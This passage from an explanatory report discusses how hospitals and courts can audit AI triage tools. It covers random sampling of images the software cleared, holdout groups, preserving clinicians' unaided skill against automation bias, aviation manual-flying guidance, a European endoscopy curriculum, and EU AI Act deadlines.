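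A useful log would include the software version, score and cut-off for each image, and when a reader opened the image, saw the software's output and recorded an opinion. It would keep the reader's first opinion if it changed, and note whether the final label came from a biopsy, a reader or a period without symptoms. Developers could then pick out human labels that may only repeat the software's output. A hospital could distinguish alerts that staff ignored from alerts that led to treatment. Building the log is mostly software work, though staff may resent a record that managers could also use to judge their speed.

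A screening programme can recover some of the unobserved outcomes missing from its logs by linking its records to a cancer registry and to the next screening round. When a woman whose mammogram the software cleared turns out to have cancer, radiologists can reread the old image to see whether the tumour was visible. They should read it mixed in with other old images, because someone who knows there was a cancer will find it more easily. This takes few readings, but the results can take years to arrive.

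### Reading a random sample of cleared cases

Radiologists can get earlier answers by reading some of the cleared images. In the earlier example of 10,000 mammograms, the software cleared 6,400, and 3 of those showed cancer. If radiologists read a random 320 of the 6,400, or 5%, each cancer has a 95% chance of escaping the sample. The chance of including at least one is

$$
1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%.
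$$

So the audit would usually contain no cancer, and a clean result would be weak evidence of a low cancer rate in the cleared pile. After 320 normal images in a row, the true rate there could still be as high as 9 per 1,000 (the upper 95% limit), above the 7 per 1,000 among all the women screened.

If the programme goes on sampling and the rate stays at 3 in 6,400, the number of readings $n$ that gives a 95% chance of including a cancer satisfies

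$$
1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{3}{6400}\right)^n = 0.95, \qquad n \approx 6{,}400 .
$$

That is 20 audits of 320, or 200,000 women screened. A centre that screens 10,000 women a year would need 20 years, while a national programme that screens a million a year would need about ten weeks. These figures also assume that the auditors recognise every cancer. At the 41% sensitivity worked out earlier for a pile with so few cancers, they would need about 15,600 readings for a 95% chance of finding one, and would recall about 50 healthy women.

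A small audit is better at catching a serious failure. If a faulty update left 30 cancers in the cleared pile instead of 3, a sample of 320 would have a 79% chance of including at least one.

### Sampling more heavily near the cut-off

Cancers are probably more common among cleared images that scored just below the cut-off, so auditors can read more of those. The table uses invented figures and splits the 320 readings evenly between two groups.

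| Cleared images | Number | Cancers | Readings | Chance of picking each image | Weight of each cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cut-off | 640 | 2 | 160 | 25% | 4 |
| All others | 5,760 | 1 | 160 | 2.8% | 36 |

The chance of including at least one cancer rises from 14% to 45%. The auditors can still estimate the total number of cancers without bias because they know each image's chance of selection. A cancer from the first group counts as 4 and one from the second as 36, and over many audits the weighted count averages 3, the true number. If the auditors had read whatever looked odd, they could not have calculated these weights.

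A single audit would still give a rough estimate. Its typical error falls only from about 8 cancers to about 6, because the third cancer is so hard to catch and counts for so much. The auditors could use all 320 readings just below the cut-off and have a 75% chance of including a cancer, but they would learn nothing about cancers to which the software gave very low scores, which might be the most worrying errors. Readings near the cut-off are most useful for deciding whether to move it.

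### Holdout groups and their limits

A holdout group is a random share of cases that professionals handle without the tool. Because the tool doesn't influence the outcomes of these cases, developers can use those outcomes to test or retrain it. The objection is that people whose cases are in the group may be harmed.

In the earlier hypothetical hospital, 40% of a group of patients would die without extra treatment and 20% with it. Suppose the hospital hides the scores of a random 5% of them, or 50 in every 1,000, and staff treat these patients as they would have before the tool arrived. About 20 of the 50 die instead of 10. In return, the hospital learns that the untreated risk is somewhere between 26% and 55%. A hospital that already knew the treatment worked could not justify this. Before knowing whether the tool helped, a hospital could randomise its introduction, for instance by randomly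 choosing when each ward starts using it. Or it could first run the tool without showing staff the scores, and compare them with what happened under ordinary care.

Courts face a similar limit. In the example of 1,000 defendants, the judge jailed 400 people whose risk of failure was 60%. If the court released a random 20 of them, about 12 would miss a court date or commit a crime, and the court could estimate the jailed group's risk at between 36% and 81%. That would be just enough to show that the tool was wrong to recommend releasing everyone, since that recommendation is wrong if the group's risk is above 35%. But some of the 12 failures could be crimes against people who never agreed to be in an experiment. Jailing people at random would be even harder to defend, because they would lose their freedom for better data. A court can more easily randomise whether the judge sees a score, as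 in Dane County, or which borderline defendants are released.

Even an extra human check can do harm. A child-welfare agency that investigated a random sample of low-scoring reports would learn a good deal, but it would also send investigators to many families who had done nothing wrong. A holdout group is easier to justify in breast screening, because the women in it would get the double reading that everyone had before algorithmic triage.

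### Which skills are worth keeping

Measures that preserve skill take time, so a hospital has to decide which skills justify them. Some clinicians expect technology to make older skills unnecessary. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive, once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they don't need to, because newer techniques can deal with many of those complications.

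In *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Rosenbluth reports that Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, makes a similar point about the stethoscope. Eighteenth-century doctors examined the heart and lungs without one, and many doctors today would struggle to do so, but he says this has done no harm. Wachter does see a danger in the present transition, because a doctor used to AI may move to a hospital that doesn't have it.

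Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist, told Rosenbluth that AI differs from earlier tools because people have to supervise it for as long as they use it. Developers train an algorithm on data from a particular time, and its performance can change as conditions do. Even new ceiling lights can make its output completely wrong, and a doctor who has lost the skill may not notice the error.

Ahmad's argument is more relevant to triage. A stethoscope doesn't decide which patients a doctor examines, and a surgeon who operates with a robot can usually see when the operation is going badly. But a radiologist doesn't see a wrongly cleared mammogram unless someone audits the cleared images, and the audit depends on the skill of the person reading them. That is a reason to preserve the skill of reading unsorted images, though perhaps not in everyone. A programme could keep a smaller group of readers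 in practice for audits and breakdowns, but it could not then quickly return to having people read every image.

Chehade's surgeons also had 15 or 20 years in which other techniques improved. Nobody can be sure that a replacement will arrive before the last people with the old skill retire.

### Working without the tool

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, and professionals who use AI could similarly schedule sessions without it. The Polish endoscopists already worked without the software on some days, yet their detection rate on those days fell. If they had lost skill, regular unaided days were not enough to prevent it. If they were only slow to readjust each time the software went off, longer blocks of unaided work might do better. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists' results stayed fairly steady after they gave up the software, which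 is compatible with this second explanation. No published trial appears to have compared different amounts of unaided practice, so nobody knows how much is enough.

The harm to patients when doctors work without the tool depends on how much the tool helps. If the software caused the whole difference between the Polish endoscopists' detection rates on days with and without it, doctors working without it would miss adenomas they would otherwise have found in about three of every 100 patients.

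A professional can also get unaided practice on every case by recording her own answer before the software's output appears. This makes a radiologist search the whole image and gives the programme a label that is independent of the software. It works for still images but not for colonoscopy, where the software marks the picture as the doctor looks. If each second look took 15 seconds (an invented figure), the 3,600 kept mammograms would take an extra 15 hours. The radiologist might also hurry her first answer because she knows help is coming. The programme could check for this by comparing first answers with biopsy results.

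The evidence for this method comes from learners. The trial with high-school students suggests that attempting a problem first protects learning, but it did not test whether experts keep a skill over years of use. There is also no good evidence that training can prevent people from deferring too readily to software. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues found no established way to eliminate automation bias and related errors, and no study of training aimed at them, in endoscopy or elsewhere.

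### Test cases and simulators

Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A message then shows whether the screener caught the weapon, so she gets practice with rare targets and prompt feedback during her ordinary work. A breast screening programme could do the same with old mammograms of known cancers.

Evans and colleagues' study in a working clinic showed that mixing test cases into routine work is practical, but nobody has tested whether it keeps radiologists skilled. The programme would have to intercept every report on a test case to prevent unnecessary patient recalls, and keep the cases out of the records that developers use to train their tools. It would also have to limit the number of test cases to avoid shifting readers' thresholds.

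Test cases can measure skill as well as maintain it. If a programme inserted 120 known cancers over a few years and its readers found 96, it could estimate their overall sensitivity at 80%, give or take 7 percentage points. It would need several times as many test cases to estimate each reader's sensitivity.

Simulators let professionals practise without risk to patients. UC San Diego Health has recently invested in simulation training, and its chief clinical and innovation officer told Rosenbluth that doctors could use it to practise procedures without AI. Radiologists can practise in a similar way on a set of old images. If ten radiologists each did two sessions of 100 mammograms a year, at the pace of Evans and colleagues' laboratory readers, the sessions would take about 60 hours in total.

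Pilots have the longest experience with simulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) notes that they know many of the hand-flown exercises in advance, so these may not reveal their true skill. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends adding unexpected exercises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers. A radiologist who sees the same test set every year could similarly memorize the cases instead of learning the skill they are meant to test.

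### Case lists for trainees

Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston hospital, told Rosenbluth that some medical schools have considered banning AI in students' first years. A ban would be easy to explain, but trainees in a small study by Orzeszko and colleagues did well after learning with software that marks polyps. The case for a ban is stronger where software removes the work altogether.

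A gentler option is to give each trainee the kind of case list described earlier, drawn from old records. Nobody appears to have tested whether trainees with such lists become better at reading cases unaided than those who learn from triaged cases. The main burden is supervision, since someone has to choose the cases and discuss the trainee's mistakes.

The random audit sample consists almost entirely of the normal images trainees need, but having trainees read it would save no senior time. They would be more likely than experienced radiologists to miss the rare cancer the audit is meant to find, so an experienced radiologist would have to read the same 320 images.

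### When a good audit makes poor practice

The same sample would give an experienced radiologist little practice in finding disease, because it would usually contain no cancer. A practice set in which half the images show cancer would give her plenty of practice, but the programme would learn nothing from it about the images its software had cleared.

One compromise is to leave a random 500 of the 10,000 mammograms untriaged and put them through ordinary double reading. On average, the software would have cleared 320 of these, the same number as in the audit, and kept the other 180, and the 500 would contain 3.5 cancers instead of 0.15. The radiologists don't know which images the software would have cleared, so they expect cancer to be as common as in ordinary screening. In the earlier model, their sensitivity would be 80% instead of 41%.

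This needs 640 more readings per 10,000 women than triage, if two radiologists also read every image that triage keeps. Women on the untriaged list may lose some benefit from the software. In AITIC, standard reading detected one fewer cancer per 1,000 women than the AI strategy. If 5% of women were untriaged, that would mean one fewer cancer detected for every 20,000 women screened. The programme could avoid most of that loss by showing radiologists the software's output after they had recorded their answers and letting them look again. It could also add five past cancer cases to the list, raising prevalence to about 17 per 1,000, as long as it left them out of the audit's results.

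Even with this arrangement, 320 cleared images have only a 14% chance of including a cancer. Each radiologist may also get little practice. If ten radiologists shared the 1,000 readings, each would read 100 untriaged images and see, on average, fewer than one real cancer. Giving all the readings to two radiologists would keep them in better practice but leave the other eight with none. Researchers have not tested the combination, and a programme would have to measure how well its readers perform unaided to learn which choice worked.

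### Rules on manual flying

Aviation has gone furthest in writing unaided practice into its guidance. The FAA safety alert *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advises airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit. At least periodically, pilots should fly the whole departure and arrival this way, and potentially the entire flight. The captain decides when it is safe, considering factors such as weather, traffic and fatigue.

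The FAA repeated this advice in 2022 and added that airlines should make sure pilots on flights with extra crew regularly get time at the controls. Both documents advise against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. A hospital that wants to copy aviation will therefore find no standard amount of unaided practice to adopt.

This guidance isn't binding, but the FAA requires some simulator training. Its 2013 rule, *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*, put more emphasis on manual handling in airlines' training requirements. Pilots must now practice flying by hand after losing reliable airspeed readings, the fault that began the Air France accident.

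Guidance may also have less effect than its wording suggests. The FAA's *SAFO Survey for Training*, designed for 324 respondents, asks operators what they did in response to the 2017 alert.

### The European endoscopy curriculum

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has less evidence to work with. There were too few prospective studies, so Mori and colleagues relied on expert opinion to set out the society's position in six statements. At least 90% of the voting experts supported each one. The statements say that doctors should have basic competence in endoscopy before they use AI, should know about automation bias, and should not rely on AI alone. The experts felt unable to recommend whether trainees should use AI from the start or only after learning the basics.

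Under the curriculum's last statement, departments should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI. If results get worse, a department may consider removing the software. But if the software stays on for every patient, the monitoring will cover only aided performance and could miss a loss of skill. The curriculum mentions that a "washout period" without AI might be needed to observe the software's effect on endoscopists, but it does not set a length or require regular unaided sessions.

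Such monitoring also takes many patients. A department would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI before the change and another 820 afterwards to have an 80% chance of identifying a fall in unaided detection from 28% to 22%. A single endoscopist would take years to do that many. The society describes its positions as educational, not as rules or a legal standard of care.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with both loops more directly. Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any feedback loops that result.

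Neither article, as adopted, requires an employer to measure unaided skill. A radiologist could know about automation bias and still be out of practice. Article 15's wording is also a better fit for a tool that updates itself than for one that a company retrains and sells as a new version, although the same skewed records could damage both.

These requirements do not yet apply, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers. According to the National Law Review, the Annex III uses include law enforcement and the covered products include medical devices, so mammography software would normally have the later date.

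The same amendment softened a duty that affects staff directly. The original Act required organisations to ensure that people who work with AI understand it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

Systems already on the market have even longer to comply. Under the amended regulation, the rules apply to a high-risk system released before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the system is intended for public authorities, its developers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The provision does not specify whether retraining on new records counts as a significant change, so a tool could spend years learning from cases it had sorted without yet being subject to Article 15.
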